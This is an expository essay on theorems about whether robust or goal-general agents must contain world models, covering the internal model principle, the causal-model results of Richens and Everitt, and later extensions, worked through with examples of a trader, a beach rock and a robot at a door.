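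Thobani's own example is a radioactive rock on a beach. Waves arrive at regular times and alternate between high and low. If the wave at time 0 is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of later waves. If it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed, where the rock stays. The rock's radioactivity serves as a clock, so its full state consists of the time and its location. Thobani then groups these states by the wave that accompanies them:

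- high wave: on the beach at an even time, or on the seabed at an odd time
- low wave: on the beach at an odd time, or on the seabed at an even time

The two groups alternate exactly as the waves do, and no wave after the first affects the rock. The rock has a faithful copy of the waves but doesn't use it. Thobani shows that the same construction works for any system that contains a clock and a record of the exosystem's initial state.

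It is less clear whether the rock contains a recoverable model. Thobani objects that the groups are defined by the waves, so in general nobody could identify a group without looking at the waves first. In this example, though, somebody with a Geiger counter could work out whether the time is even or odd and predict the next wave. That person has to know that the waves alternate, so the model is arguably in the person and not in the rock.

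Taken literally, Wonham's internal stability assumption excludes both the unconnected clocks and the rock. It requires the whole system to reach the matching states from *any* starting state, which Thobani's statement of the assumption leaves out. Two unconnected clocks that start an hour apart stay an hour apart, and if somebody carries the rock from the beach to the seabed, it stays out of step with the waves.

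It doesn't exclude Thobani's other example, a bicycle with a suspension spring riding over bumps that gradually flatten out. The spring's length follows the height of the ground, whatever length it starts at, and regulation counts as perfect once the ground is level. This match meets the definition of a copy, but it lasts only as long as the ground keeps pressing on the spring. An integrator holds its value even without an input signal.

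Thobani treats the rock as the more serious problem, because a theorem could exclude the spring by forbidding outside influence during perfect regulation. The bicycle is harder for a robustness condition to exclude. It still ends up level if the rider is heavier or the spring is stiffer, so it is robust, but only because level ground makes any bicycle level. Robustness excludes it only if the family varies what the controller has to do.

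A lookup table that lists the right action for every history and every goal has zero regret by construction. It has no state that changes along with the environment, so it contains neither a copy nor a used model. It does contain a recoverable model, because Richens and colleagues' procedure takes only the policy as input and so returns the same result for the table as for any other agent that makes the same choices.

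A limit on size excludes the lookup table, but enlarging the perturbation family doesn't, because somebody can always add rows. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has up to 20 × 100ᵗ histories of t steps. For ten steps, that is up to 2 × 10²¹ rows for each goal. No physical agent stores that many, so a real agent must compress the table somehow, though the size limit alone doesn't show that the result is a model.

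### What a better robustness condition would fix

Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that seeks mathematical descriptions of agents, have asked whether the abstract principle could serve as a selection theorem. They like its notion of a model that changes as the environment does, but robustness answers only some of their objections.

One problem is that the controller has to run on its own state whenever it is succeeding, while real agents keep observing and correcting. Wonham's second assertion derives this autonomy instead of assuming it, but still requires zero error. Treating small errors as zero might fix this, but it can fail in chaotic systems, where an error of 0.001 that doubles at every step exceeds 1 after ten steps. Choosing a different perturbation family won't help, because the problem is how success is defined.

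Robustness is better at supplying the missing causal link. People expect an agent's model of the world to update when the world changes, but the abstract principle requires only that the two run in parallel. If the family includes sudden changes to the environment's state and the agent must recover from each, the agent must also receive some information about the change, even if only an error signal.

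Robustness also addresses the objection that the controller need not do anything. The abstract conditions describe how the whole system evolves, and the rock satisfies them without affecting the waves. Francis and Wonham's linear theorem excludes such a passive controller because it places the model inside the feedback loop. For trained agents, a family whose members need different actions would likewise exclude an agent that does nothing.

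The principle covers only the good states, and a richer family does much less to fix this limitation. The agent on the ring has a perfect final score, yet it stands still and waits whenever it is off the target. With the agent on 7 and the target on 3, waiting takes four steps, while walking left to meet the target takes two. No test of the final error would detect this difference, however many rings it included. Keeping track of a target it had not yet reached would improve the agent's score only if the score counted the time taken or the regret over the whole episode.

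The last of these objections is randomness, which robustness doesn't address. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the target moves left or right at each step. An agent that can't see the tosses has one chance in 1,024 of staying with the target for ten steps. Such an agent can't regulate perfectly, so a theorem about perfect regulators doesn't apply to it. A theorem for random environments needs a probabilistic model and a score that compares the agent with the best achievable performance, and the definitions of Richens and colleagues include both.

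### From a recoverable model to a used one

Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their result establishes that the policy encodes a world model, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)", and they make no claim about what the agent knows. The lookup table shows that a policy can encode a world model without using it to plan.

They reply that recoverability still constrains what the agent must have learned. If a procedure turns every good enough policy into accurate transition probabilities, then any training method that produces such a policy also provides a way to estimate those probabilities, so training needs at least as much information as the estimate does. Estimating a probability near one half to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 9,600 independent observations. An agent that starts with no relevant knowledge and sees far fewer transitions than that cannot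 reliably end up with a policy from which the probability can be recovered that precisely. The argument also holds for lookup tables, since whoever filled in the table needed the same information.

This is also why a recoverable model is more informative about the environment than the beliefs that older representation theorems assign to agents. Savage's theorem treats an agent with consistent preferences as if it maximised expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues note that it may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random, and those beliefs need not be related to the actual environment. Their own procedure recovers the environment's real probabilities to within an error bound.

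They also argue that a world model must be encoded in the activations (the internal values a network computes while it runs), because the policy is a function of them. This is true only in a loose sense. The procedure requires the agent's choices on many goals, but the activations for one goal only have to determine one choice, so the complete model need not be present in the network at any one time.

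Interpretability researchers test more directly whether a network uses a representation, by altering it and checking that the network's behaviour changes as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning, because requiring such consistent behaviour comes close to assuming a causal world model. The warning is fair for a theorem that takes the consistency as a premise, but it has less force against an experiment because the network could fail the test.

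A theorem can prove that an agent uses a model only by assuming something about the agent's internal structure. Wentworth does this in his version of the good regulator theorem by splitting the regulator in two. One part sees the evidence and writes a summary. The other learns which game is being played and acts on the summary. Suppose one piece of evidence makes "left" 60 per cent likely and another makes it 70 per cent likely. A bet that costs 0.65 and pays 1 if the answer is "left" is worth taking only in the second case, so the summary must distinguish the two. If bets can be offered at any price, the summary must preserve the exact probability. The regulator uses the model by construction, because the evidence can affect the action only through the summary.

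An environment can impose a similar bottleneck without any assumption about the network's layout. In a variant of the ring example, the agent sees the target once before the lights go out. A bell later rings without warning, and the agent must press whichever of twelve buttons matches the target's current square. Its inputs no longer contain the answer by then. The twelve possible starting squares require twelve different buttons, so the agent's memory must have at least twelve distinguishable states, and swapping one for another changes the button it presses.

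The agent could meet this demand by storing the starting square and the elapsed time, the same two facts the rock carries. Unlike the rock, the agent needs them to succeed. The target's law of motion might then be encoded in how the agent's memory updates at each step, or only in the calculation it does when the bell rings, and the task doesn't determine which.

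## Distribution shift as the replacement

Machine-learning researchers call success under changed conditions "robustness to distribution shift." This sounds similar to structural stability, but it doesn't specify which changes count, and until they are specified, we can't conclude anything about what the system contains. The heater's preset rule is robust to any change in the heater's speed but fails when the gain changes. An image classifier may handle objects in new positions but fail on pictures from a different camera.

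In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under every shift in a specified family must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The model is recoverable, but the theorem leaves open whether the agent uses it.

### Local interventions and their mixtures

The causal models in the theorem are causal Bayesian networks. Such a network has a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and a table for each variable that gives the probabilities of its values given the values of its direct causes. The network also predicts the results of an intervention, a change that somebody makes to a variable from outside. The notation do(X = 1) means forcing X to be 1 while every other variable keeps its table.

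A local intervention replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), where the function f does not depend on any other variable. Forcing X to be 1 is the simplest case. Moving an object three places to the right is another, and so is swapping "yes" and "no". After the intervention, the variable's table becomes

P(v | direct causes; after) = the sum of P(v′ | direct causes) over all v′ with f(v′) = v.

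A mixture of local interventions picks one of several at random, with stated probabilities. For example, adding random noise to a quantity is a mixture of many small displacements. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) illustrates the need for mixtures with a coin that always lands heads. A single local intervention can only leave it at heads or make it always land tails. A mixture that forces heads with probability 2/3 and tails with probability 1/3 makes the outcome random.

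Richens and Everitt restrict the family of shifts to local interventions because more general ones can presuppose the causal graph. For example, a shift that makes Y depend on X is impossible if Y already causes X, since the two would then cause each other. Choosing the shifts would therefore require knowing whether Y causes X, which is part of what the theorem is supposed to recover. Local interventions avoid this problem because they are possible under every graph.

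The family includes all mixtures of local interventions on any of the environment's variables, even those the agent never observes. It also includes hiding some of the agent's inputs.

### Reading probabilities off a trader's decisions

An example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. A trader decides each evening whether to open a stall in the town square the next day. Opening pays +1 if a crowd comes (Y = 1) and −1 if it doesn't (Y = 0), and staying home pays 0. On some days a band plays in the square (X = 1). A crowd comes with probability 0.8 if the town makes the band play, do(X = 1), and with probability 0.3 if the town bans the band, do(X = 0). The trader decides before seeing the band or the crowd.

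Suppose an observer knows the payoffs but not the probabilities. If the band plays every day, opening earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so a trader with zero regret opens. The observer learns only that a crowd is more likely than not.

A mixture reveals more. Let the police close the square with probability r, which is do(Y = 0), and let the band play by order on the remaining days. The trader knows r but not what will happen on a particular day. Opening now earns

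0.6(1 − r) − r = 0.6 − 1.6r,

which reaches zero at r = 0.375. An optimal trader opens when r is below this value and stays at home when it is above. At the switching point, a crowd comes on exactly half the days. If p is the unknown probability of a crowd when the band plays, then p(1 − r) = 0.5, and the observer gets p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The observer recovers the 0.3 by the same method. With the band banned, an optimal trader stays at home, so the observer mixes in a fraction r of days on which a crowd is certain, do(Y = 1). The trader starts opening when r reaches 2/7, and solving p(1 − r) + r = 0.5 gives p = 0.3. The two probabilities differ, so the band must affect the crowd.

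The observer can then work out how often the band plays. Suppose that it plays on 60 per cent of days when nobody interferes. A crowd then comes with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. Mixing these ordinary days with closures gives a switching point of 1/6, from which the observer recovers the crowd's probability of 0.6. If the band plays with probability x, then 0.3 + 0.5x = 0.6, so x = 0.6. The observer can infer this from the trader's decisions even though the band doesn't appear in the trader's payoff and the trader never sees it before deciding.

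The trader could not have learned all this from ordinary records of bands and crowds, because the same records would result if musicians went wherever a crowd had gathered. Ordering the band to play would then have no effect on the crowd, which would still come with probability 0.6, and the best policy would be to stop opening at r = 1/6. A trader who wrongly believed that the band draws the crowd would keep opening until r = 0.375, losing an average of 0.25 a day just before that point.

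Richens and Everitt conclude from cases like this that if the training data do not determine which way the arrow points, no training method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts unless it relies on extra assumptions that happen to be true. More data of the right kind would help. For example, if closing the square changed how often the band played, the crowd would have to be a cause of the band.

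### The three theorems

The theorems rest on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision does not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects the payoff. The trader satisfies this because opening the stall attracts neither bands nor crowds. The second is that at least two environments have no optimal policy in common. Otherwise, an agent could do the same thing everywhere without needing to know anything, like the fixed putter on the sloping green. Richens and Everitt also assume that every variable has finitely many values, that the list of variables includes all common causes, and that the payoff function is known.

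- Theorem 1: for almost all environments that satisfy the assumptions, the optimal policies under all the shifts determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the payoff, directly or indirectly.
- Theorem 2: if the policies have regret of at most δ under every shift, they determine an approximate causal model. Each probability in it is within γ(δ) of the true one, where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly in δ while δ is small.
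- Theorem 3: in the other direction, anyone with the true causal model can work out an optimal policy for any payoff that depends on its variables, even under interventions that aren't local. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly in ε.

"Almost all" here means that an environment whose probabilities and payoffs were drawn at random from a smooth distribution would have zero chance of being an exception. Exceptions require an exact coincidence. In an example by Richens and Everitt, X affects only how widely Y varies around zero, and the payoff depends on Y in such a way that only its average matters. Changing X then never changes the best decision, so X's effect can't be inferred from the decisions.

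*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition behind Theorem 1. An agent that keeps its payoff high under all these disturbances must know how the payoff's direct causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on back through the graph. The proof also starts with the variables in the payoff function and works backwards. To isolate one variable, it fixes the others, so that the variable responds only to its direct causes.

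Each step also uses a switching point. Suppose one decision is better than another by an amount A under the intervention of interest, and worse by an amount B under a second intervention. The switch occurs at r = A/(A + B). Because the second intervention fixes every variable, the payoff function alone determines B, and the observer can then solve for A. In the stall example, A is 0.6 and B is 1.

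### How much regret blurs the model

Now let the trader have a regret of up to 0.1 under every shift. When the band plays by order, the trader may stop opening as soon as opening earns no more than 0.1, at r = 0.3125, or may continue until it loses 0.1, at r = 0.4375. The observer's estimate of the 0.8 can therefore fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. For a general regret δ, the estimate lies between 0.8/(1 + δ) and 0.8/(1 − δ), so for small δ the error is at most about 0.8δ, which is the linear growth in Theorem 2.

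Regret can also make an arrow undetectable. An observer who knows that the regret is at most 0.1 can be sure that the probability of a crowd is at least 0.65 with the band and at most 0.43 without it. These ranges don't overlap, so the band must affect the probability of a crowd. If the allowed regret rises to 0.2, the two limits meet at 0.53, and the observer may no longer be able to tell whether the band has an effect. Richens and Everitt leave the arrow out in such cases, so their recovered graph may lack weak causes but contains no false ones.

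A linear error bound is less reassuring for variables further from the payoff. To estimate how often the band plays, the observer has to combine three estimates, each with its own error. If the true value is 0.6, the result can be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.88 at a regret of 0.1. For small δ, the worst error is about 2.7δ, compared with 0.8δ for the crowd. The theorem holds in both cases, but the factor multiplying δ depends on the environment and can be large where a cause acts weakly or through several steps.

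Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method in simulation, on 1,000 random environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other, a random payoff function and a yes-or-no decision. The simulated agent made the better decision unless the worse one was within the allowed regret, in which case it chose between the two at random. When the allowed regret was 30 per cent of the difference in expected payoff between the two decisions before any shift, the method still found the right direction of causation in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The error appeared to grow less than proportionally with the regret.

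These results are encouraging for the recovery method, but they are only weak evidence about trained networks. Richens and Everitt calculated the simulated agent's decisions from the true probabilities instead of training a network, which might have failed to learn them. The simulated world was also very small, with only two variables.

### How the condition compares with structural stability

The family easily meets the first of the five requirements, since the shifts change the environment but not the agent's rule. They don't change the agent's payoff either, because Richens and Everitt treat changes of goal separately.

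The second requirement is one fixed system for the whole family, but Theorem 1 concerns a collection of policies, one for each shift, however they were produced. If an engineer retrained a network from scratch after every shift, the collection would still determine the causal model, but the information could come from the new training data each time, and no single network would need to contain it. To get a result about one agent, Richens and Everitt give a single policy the shift σ as an extra input, so the agent knows which shift has occurred.

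A controller in the regulator problem isn't told how the system has changed, and the heater's controller would need no stored state if it knew the gain. Telling the trader about the shift does much less to remove the need for prior knowledge, because the label describes a change and not its result. "The band plays every day" doesn't reveal how often the band attracts a crowd, so the trader still has to know the 0.8. If the label were "a crowd comes on 80 per cent of days", the trader could decide from the label alone, and the decisions would reveal nothing about the band. The theorem therefore depends on stating each shift relative to a baseline that the agent has to know already.

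Richens and Everitt defend the extra input by pointing out that known shifts are the easier case. An agent that has low regret without knowing σ would also have low regret if it received σ and ignored it, so the theorem applies to that agent too. It also applies to an agent that infers the shift from its observations, if acting on the inference keeps its regret low. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, and must work out how it changes the meaning of their symptoms.

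This reply is logically sound, but under unknown shifts there may be no successful agents for the theorem to apply to. A trader who sees nothing beforehand and doesn't know the shift must open with the same probability whether a crowd is certain or impossible, so the regret is at least 0.5 in one of those cases. An agent can achieve low regret under unknown shifts only if its observations reveal enough about the shift before it has to act.

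Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, study agents that have to learn about a shift while acting, such as a delivery rover in unfamiliar weather. Their agent keeps a joint probability distribution over the state of the world and the shift, and updates it after each observation. Sometimes the observations can't identify the shift. For example, if a fair coin now lands heads three times in four, the shift may be turning half of the tails into heads, or it may be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the best achievable value is still piecewise linear and convex in the agent's beliefs, which standard planning methods require. This shows how an agent with a causal model can handle unknown shifts, but not that every agent that handles them has such a model.

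The shifts meet the third requirement, richness, mainly because they include mixtures. An observer who could only force the band to play or forbid it would learn that a crowd is more likely than not with the band and less likely than not without it, which is true of countless pairs of probabilities. The shifts also have to be large, unlike in control theory. Paunonen and Pohjolainen needed only arbitrarily small changes to the plant, because any change to the plant changes the input it requires. A yes-or-no decision doesn't change until the environment crosses a threshold. If the police never closed the square on more than 30 per cent of days, an optimal trader would open under every shift, and the observer could conclude only that the probability, actually 0.8, is at least 0.71.

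The fourth requirement is that something stays the same across the family. In the control theorem, the plant varies and the controller contains a model of the exosystem, which doesn't vary. Here the family varies every mechanism in the environment, and the observer can recover those same mechanisms because each one stays intact while the others change. The band's effect on the crowd is the same at every value of r, since the police only reduce the number of days on which that effect operates. When the observer turns to how often the band plays, the band's own habits are what stays the same.

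The recovered model covers far more of the world than an integrator does, but it is static. The trader makes a single decision without memory, so, unlike in Wonham's version of the principle, no internal state runs in step with the environment.

The condition does best on the fifth requirement, strictness. The control theorem requires an error of exactly zero, while Theorem 2 allows a small regret and bounds the resulting error in the model. However, the regret must stay small under every shift, and a small average would be a much weaker condition. Suppose the trader believes that the band draws a crowd with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, and so stops opening at r = 1/6. The mistake costs 0.33 a day at that point, but only 0.035 when averaged over all values of r from 0 to 1. Researchers usually report average scores, and a good average wouldn't rule out an error of this size.

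### When the decision changes the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes the heater, because the controller's power changes the temperature. It also excludes most control problems and most of what people call AI agents, leaving tasks such as classification and forecasting. Richens and Everitt thought the assumption mainly simplified their proofs and expected that somebody could remove it.

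Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result that allows mediation. Mediation means that a decision affects the payoff through the environment, as when a factory robot moves parts around. Their method extracts the causal model from optimal policies. Their short companion paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), describes the case of small but nonzero regret as work in progress.

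An example from their workshop paper shows how the extraction works with mediation. The agent's decision D affects B, B affects A, and each variable is 0 or 1. The payoff is 1 if D equals A and 0 otherwise. Forcing B to 0 cuts the path from the decision to A, so Richens and Everitt's method can then solve the problem. The observer mixes this intervention with one that forces A to 1. The agent switches its decision when the first intervention has a weight of 5/7, which gives a probability of 0.5/(5/7) = 0.7 that A is 0 when B is 0. Repeating the procedure with B forced to 1 gives a probability of 0.1, so B must be a cause of A.

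The method in the workshop paper requires the observer to know the decision's direct causes, its direct effects, any other direct causes of those effects, and the arrows among all these variables. The observer must also know the probability tables of the variables that the decision directly affects. In Ceriscioli and Mohan's example, an agent controls a garden sprinkler and knows the month. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler can wet the grass. The payoff rewards wet grass and penalises sprinkler use. Taken literally, the assumptions supply the whole graph and the table for wet grass, so the agent's decisions reveal only the probabilities of the months and of rain in each month. The assumptions may be stronger than necessary, because the example with A and B treats one of the supposedly known arrows as unknown and recovers it.

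For the heater, the observer would need to know in advance the table that links power to temperature, which contains the gain. People would most expect a capable agent to know what its own actions do, and this version of the method assumes that knowledge instead of recovering it.

The same work covers several agents in one environment. Even if only one of them is robust, an observer can treat the others' decisions as ordinary random variables, recover the model from the robust agent, and then calculate good policies for the rest. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply the method to tasks that require a sequence of decisions, by drawing the variables at each moment as separate parts of one large graph.

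### Smaller families and missing shifts

No real agent has low regret under every mixture of interventions on every variable, so it matters what smaller families can establish. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. In the stall example, we can work it out for an optimal trader:

| Shifts the trader must handle | What the decisions reveal |
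|---|---|
| Closures of the square, at any rate r, with the band left alone | A crowd comes on 60 per cent of ordinary days; nothing about the band |
| Band ordered to play or banned, no mixtures | The band makes a crowd likely; no exact probabilities |
| Band ordered to play, closures at r = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on | With the band, the probability of a crowd is between 0.71 and 0.83 |
| All mixtures | 0.8 with the band, 0.3 without it, and how often the band plays |

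The third row is the most practical. Eleven shifts are enough to place the probability within a range of 0.12, although the full family is infinite. A theorem for limited families would have to generalise this count to environments with many variables, where the number of combinations grows very quickly.

*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, 2026) studies a much narrower kind of variation, in which only the agents' actions change. In the training data, each agent follows an expert with probability 1 − σ and acts at random with probability σ (here a number, not a shift). Without this randomness, a learner can't separate the effects of an action from the hidden intentions behind it. For instance, a car may always move when its neighbour does because both drivers are waiting for the same green light. On three coordination tasks with two to four agents,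 errors in the recovered causal structure fell steadily as σ increased. When the agents later behaved adversarially, the error in predicting how well their policies would perform fell by up to about a hundredfold.

These experiments measure how much variation the training data need, but one result also bears on what a successful agent must contain. Across 1,240 trained models, those with better causal graphs also predicted better, but the link disappeared once Ghosh took σ into account, and a model with no explicit graph did equally well on the same data. The graph helped mainly when agents saw only part of the scene or faced new layouts. Good prediction after a shift is therefore weak evidence that a network stores its knowledge as an explicit graph. This doesn't contradict Richens and Everitt, whose result requires only that the causal model be recoverable.

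Some shifts fall outside the theorem's family. One kind changes the set of variables, as would happen if a second market opened across the river and competed for the crowd. Another is selection bias, where a case's features affect whether it appears in the data. The trader's records would be biased if they came only from colleagues who had sold well, because days without a crowd would be missing.

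The theorem still applies to an agent that handles these shifts as well as the local interventions, so leaving them out doesn't weaken it. The omission does matter for the converse, Theorem 3, which guarantees low regret for an agent with an accurate causal model only under interventions on variables in that model. So a trader who knows all three probabilities exactly may still do badly once the other market opens.

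## Many goals as the replacement

A trained agent can also be given varied goals in an environment that stays the same. A cleaning robot, for instance, may get a new job every hour in a building whose doors and lifts always behave the same way. The perturbation family is then a set of goals that share one environment.

Richens and colleagues built their theorem on this kind of variation. They were responding to Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by reacting to it, without learning a representation. They proved that if an agent reaches enough goals well enough, anyone could compute a model of the world from its policy. In that sense, at least, the agent must have learned a representation. The result depends more on which goals the agent reaches than on how many.

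### Goals that make the agent commit

The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees the current state. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P_ss′(a), or P for short. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and when to reach them: now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals in a fixed order form a sequence, and the number of sub-goals is its depth, n. Sequences joined by "or" form an either-or goal. In an example by Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, looking for the engineer is the better plan. A competent robot's choice therefore shows which plan is more likely to succeed.

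Competence here means a failure rate of at most δ. On every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have. With δ = 0.1, an agent must reach at least 54 per cent on a goal where the best policy reaches 60 per cent. The agent must also be deterministic, meaning that the same history and goal always produce the same action.

### Reading a probability off the first move

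Suppose that a robot's push opens a certain door with probability 0.7, and that the door closes again afterwards. An observer who doesn't know the 0.7 can recover it by the procedure of Richens and colleagues:

1. The observer fixes a number of pushes, say ten, and a threshold k.
2. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal. It must turn left first and then make ten pushes of which at most k succeed, or turn right first and then make ten pushes of which more than k succeed.
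3. The observer records only the robot's first turn, and repeats the question for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
4. The smallest k at which the robot turns left, divided by ten, is the estimate.

After the first turn, the robot can only keep returning to the door and pushing. It can't improve its odds, so the probability of each branch can be calculated from ten independent pushes. At most six pushes succeed with probability 0.35, and at most seven with probability 0.62. An optimal robot therefore turns right at k = 6 and left at k = 7, which gives the correct estimate of 0.7. The published pseudocode subtracts half a step, which allows a tighter bound when δ is small, and so returns 0.65. Repeating this process for every state, action and outcome gives the full table of transition probabilities.

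A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can make some wrong turns. It may turn left as early as k = 6 or keep turning right through k = 7. It must choose correctly at k = 5 and k = 8, because the worse branch has less than half the chance of the better one. The estimate is then 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

The robot has to commit before its first push, so it can't learn the odds by trying the door. This is why reacting to the world, as Brooks recommended, doesn't help with these goals.

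If P̂ is the estimate, the general bound on its error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push takes two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing and one for the outcome. The first turn takes one more, so N pushes make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Some values of the bound are:

| Depth n | Pushes | P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.5, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
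| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.005 |

An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve only a tenth of what is possible, but its bound at depth 1,001 is about as tight as that of a much better agent at depth 101. In 500 pushes, the number of successes is almost always close to its average, so at most thresholds one branch is almost certain to fail, and even a poor agent has to avoid it.

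For P = 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is larger than P itself. Suppose a push jams the door one time in 100. Fifty pushes produce no jam with probability 0.61, so at every threshold the best first turn is the same as for a door that never jams. Richens and colleagues conclude that the agent may not need to learn some rare transitions.

This is true of the goals in their proof, but their assumption covers all goals of that depth, and some are more demanding. Suppose the building also contains a fair coin, and the robot can meet its goal either by jamming the door with one push or by flipping seven heads in a row. It should push the door, because a jam has probability 1/100 and seven heads 1/128. If the goal requires only six heads, which have probability 1/64, it should flip the coin. A robot that chooses correctly in both cases has to know roughly how rare jams are, so only much rarer events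 are safe to ignore.

### A million goals that reveal no probability

Suppose instead that every goal is to land in some chosen set of states right after the first action. With 20 states, there are more than a million such sets. For each set, a perfect agent picks the action most likely to land in it. Richens and colleagues prove that these choices place no limit on any single transition probability.

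The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effects. Every action is then equally good for every goal, so any pattern of choices is optimal, and the shared transition probabilities can take any values. Someone who sees only the agent's choices therefore can't rule out this environment, or any value for the transition probability in question.

The proof relies on ties, but the conclusion hardly changes without them. Suppose that pushing opens the door with probability 0.9 and pulling with probability 0.7. Now suppose that a draw that ignores the robot's action decides the outcome 99 times in 100. Pushing is still slightly better than pulling, whatever the odds in the draw, and a one-step agent needs only a ranking of its actions, so the best choices stay the same. But both probabilities are now within 0.01 of the draw's odds, which could be anything.

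The trader in the town square also made a single decision, but an observer could recover the 0.8 by comparing the chance of a crowd with the known rate of closures. In the door example, the known numbers come from the count of successful pushes. With plain one-step goals, the observer can compare unknown probabilities only with each other.

### Recovery from an agent that fails some goals completely

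Richens and colleagues tested recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. The experiment used a simplified procedure whose goals compare an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures.

At every amount of training and every depth, the agents failed some goals completely. Their worst-case failure rate was therefore 1, and the theorem gives no guarantee at that value. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average. For agents trained for 10,000 steps, the mean error was 0.066 with goals of depth up to 10, 0.034 at 50 and 0.031 at 600. For agents trained for only 500 steps, deeper goals barely helped, reducing the error from 0.171 to 0.155.

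The error that remains at great depth probably comes from the agents' own limited experience. Ten thousand random steps give an average of 100 tries for each of the 100 state-action pairs, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

The agents planned with an explicit model that they had estimated from experience, although the procedure used only their choices. So the experiment shows that the method can extract a built-in model, but it isn't evidence that a network would develop a model on its own.

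### Random choices, average scores and simpler goals

Many trained agents choose partly at random, which the original theorem doesn't allow. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves a version for random policies with δ below 1/2. Some limit like this is unavoidable with these goals. A robot that tosses a coin to choose its first turn and then does its best succeeds half the time at every threshold, because the chances of the two branches add up to one. So its failure rate never exceeds 1/2, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below the limit, randomness makes the bound looser, at about 0.12 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pushes.

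The requirement of a low failure rate on *every* goal is harder to defend, since the agents in the experiment didn't come close to meeting it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only a low average regret over goals of the door type, and also allows random policies. Under these weaker assumptions, however, part of the error no longer shrinks as the goals get deeper.

With very long goals, a robot that mistakes a probability of 0.2 for 0.8 turns the wrong way at about 60 per cent of the thresholds and almost always fails there. If it makes this mistake for one transition in twelve and knows the rest exactly, its average regret is about 0.05. The average error in the recovered model is also about 0.05, and longer goals can't reduce that error.

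Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, using goals with only two sequences, much like those in the experiment. By comparison, the either-or goal built on "at most six of ten pushes succeed" joins 1,024 sequences, because the formal language treats every order of successes and failures as a separate sequence. If a door opens with probability 0.3, an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row (0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row (0.240). These two choices alone place the door's probability of opening between 0.276 and 0.318. The error falls roughly in proportion to log n/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

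The drawback is that long runs almost never happen. Fifty failures in a row at this door occur about once in 55 million tries. The condition requires the agent to get within a fixed fraction of that chance, which nobody could measure by counting successes. An observer can still ask for the agent's first move, but the training score would barely reward the agent for getting it right.

### What the agent must remember

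The results so far assume that the agent sees the state. Cifuentes extends them to agents that see little or nothing, as long as the goals refer to the true states. A robot with no sensors can pursue the door goals by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time and will eventually push the door often enough. It needs to know the odds only for its first turn, and may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, and may fail if delay matters. Real tasks usually have at least one of these features, so the extension may not apply to them.

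Nayebi deals with observations directly, through bets. Before a given series of actions takes place, the agent bets for or against some event in the observations that follow.

Suppose a door looks the same whether or not the caretaker has locked it. A push opens it with probability 0.9 if it is unlocked and 0.1 if it is locked. The robot saw the caretaker pass earlier, with or without the key. If the robot's memory is the same in both cases, it has to make the same bet in both, and its average regret is at least 0.44. A robot with lower regret must therefore remember the difference. This result is closer to the control theorem than anything in the fully observed case. Like the memory of the agent with the twelve buttons, the robot's memory is a model that it uses, though only of one fact.

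You can't tell from bets at even odds how confident the agent should be. Nayebi proves this with an example equivalent to a card in a sealed envelope. The card is red with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.9 in another, but the best bet is the same in both worlds for every possible question about what the robot will see. Looking at the card ten times doesn't help, since it shows the same colour each time. Unlike pushes on a door, repeated looks aren't independent, so deeper goals provide no known numbers.

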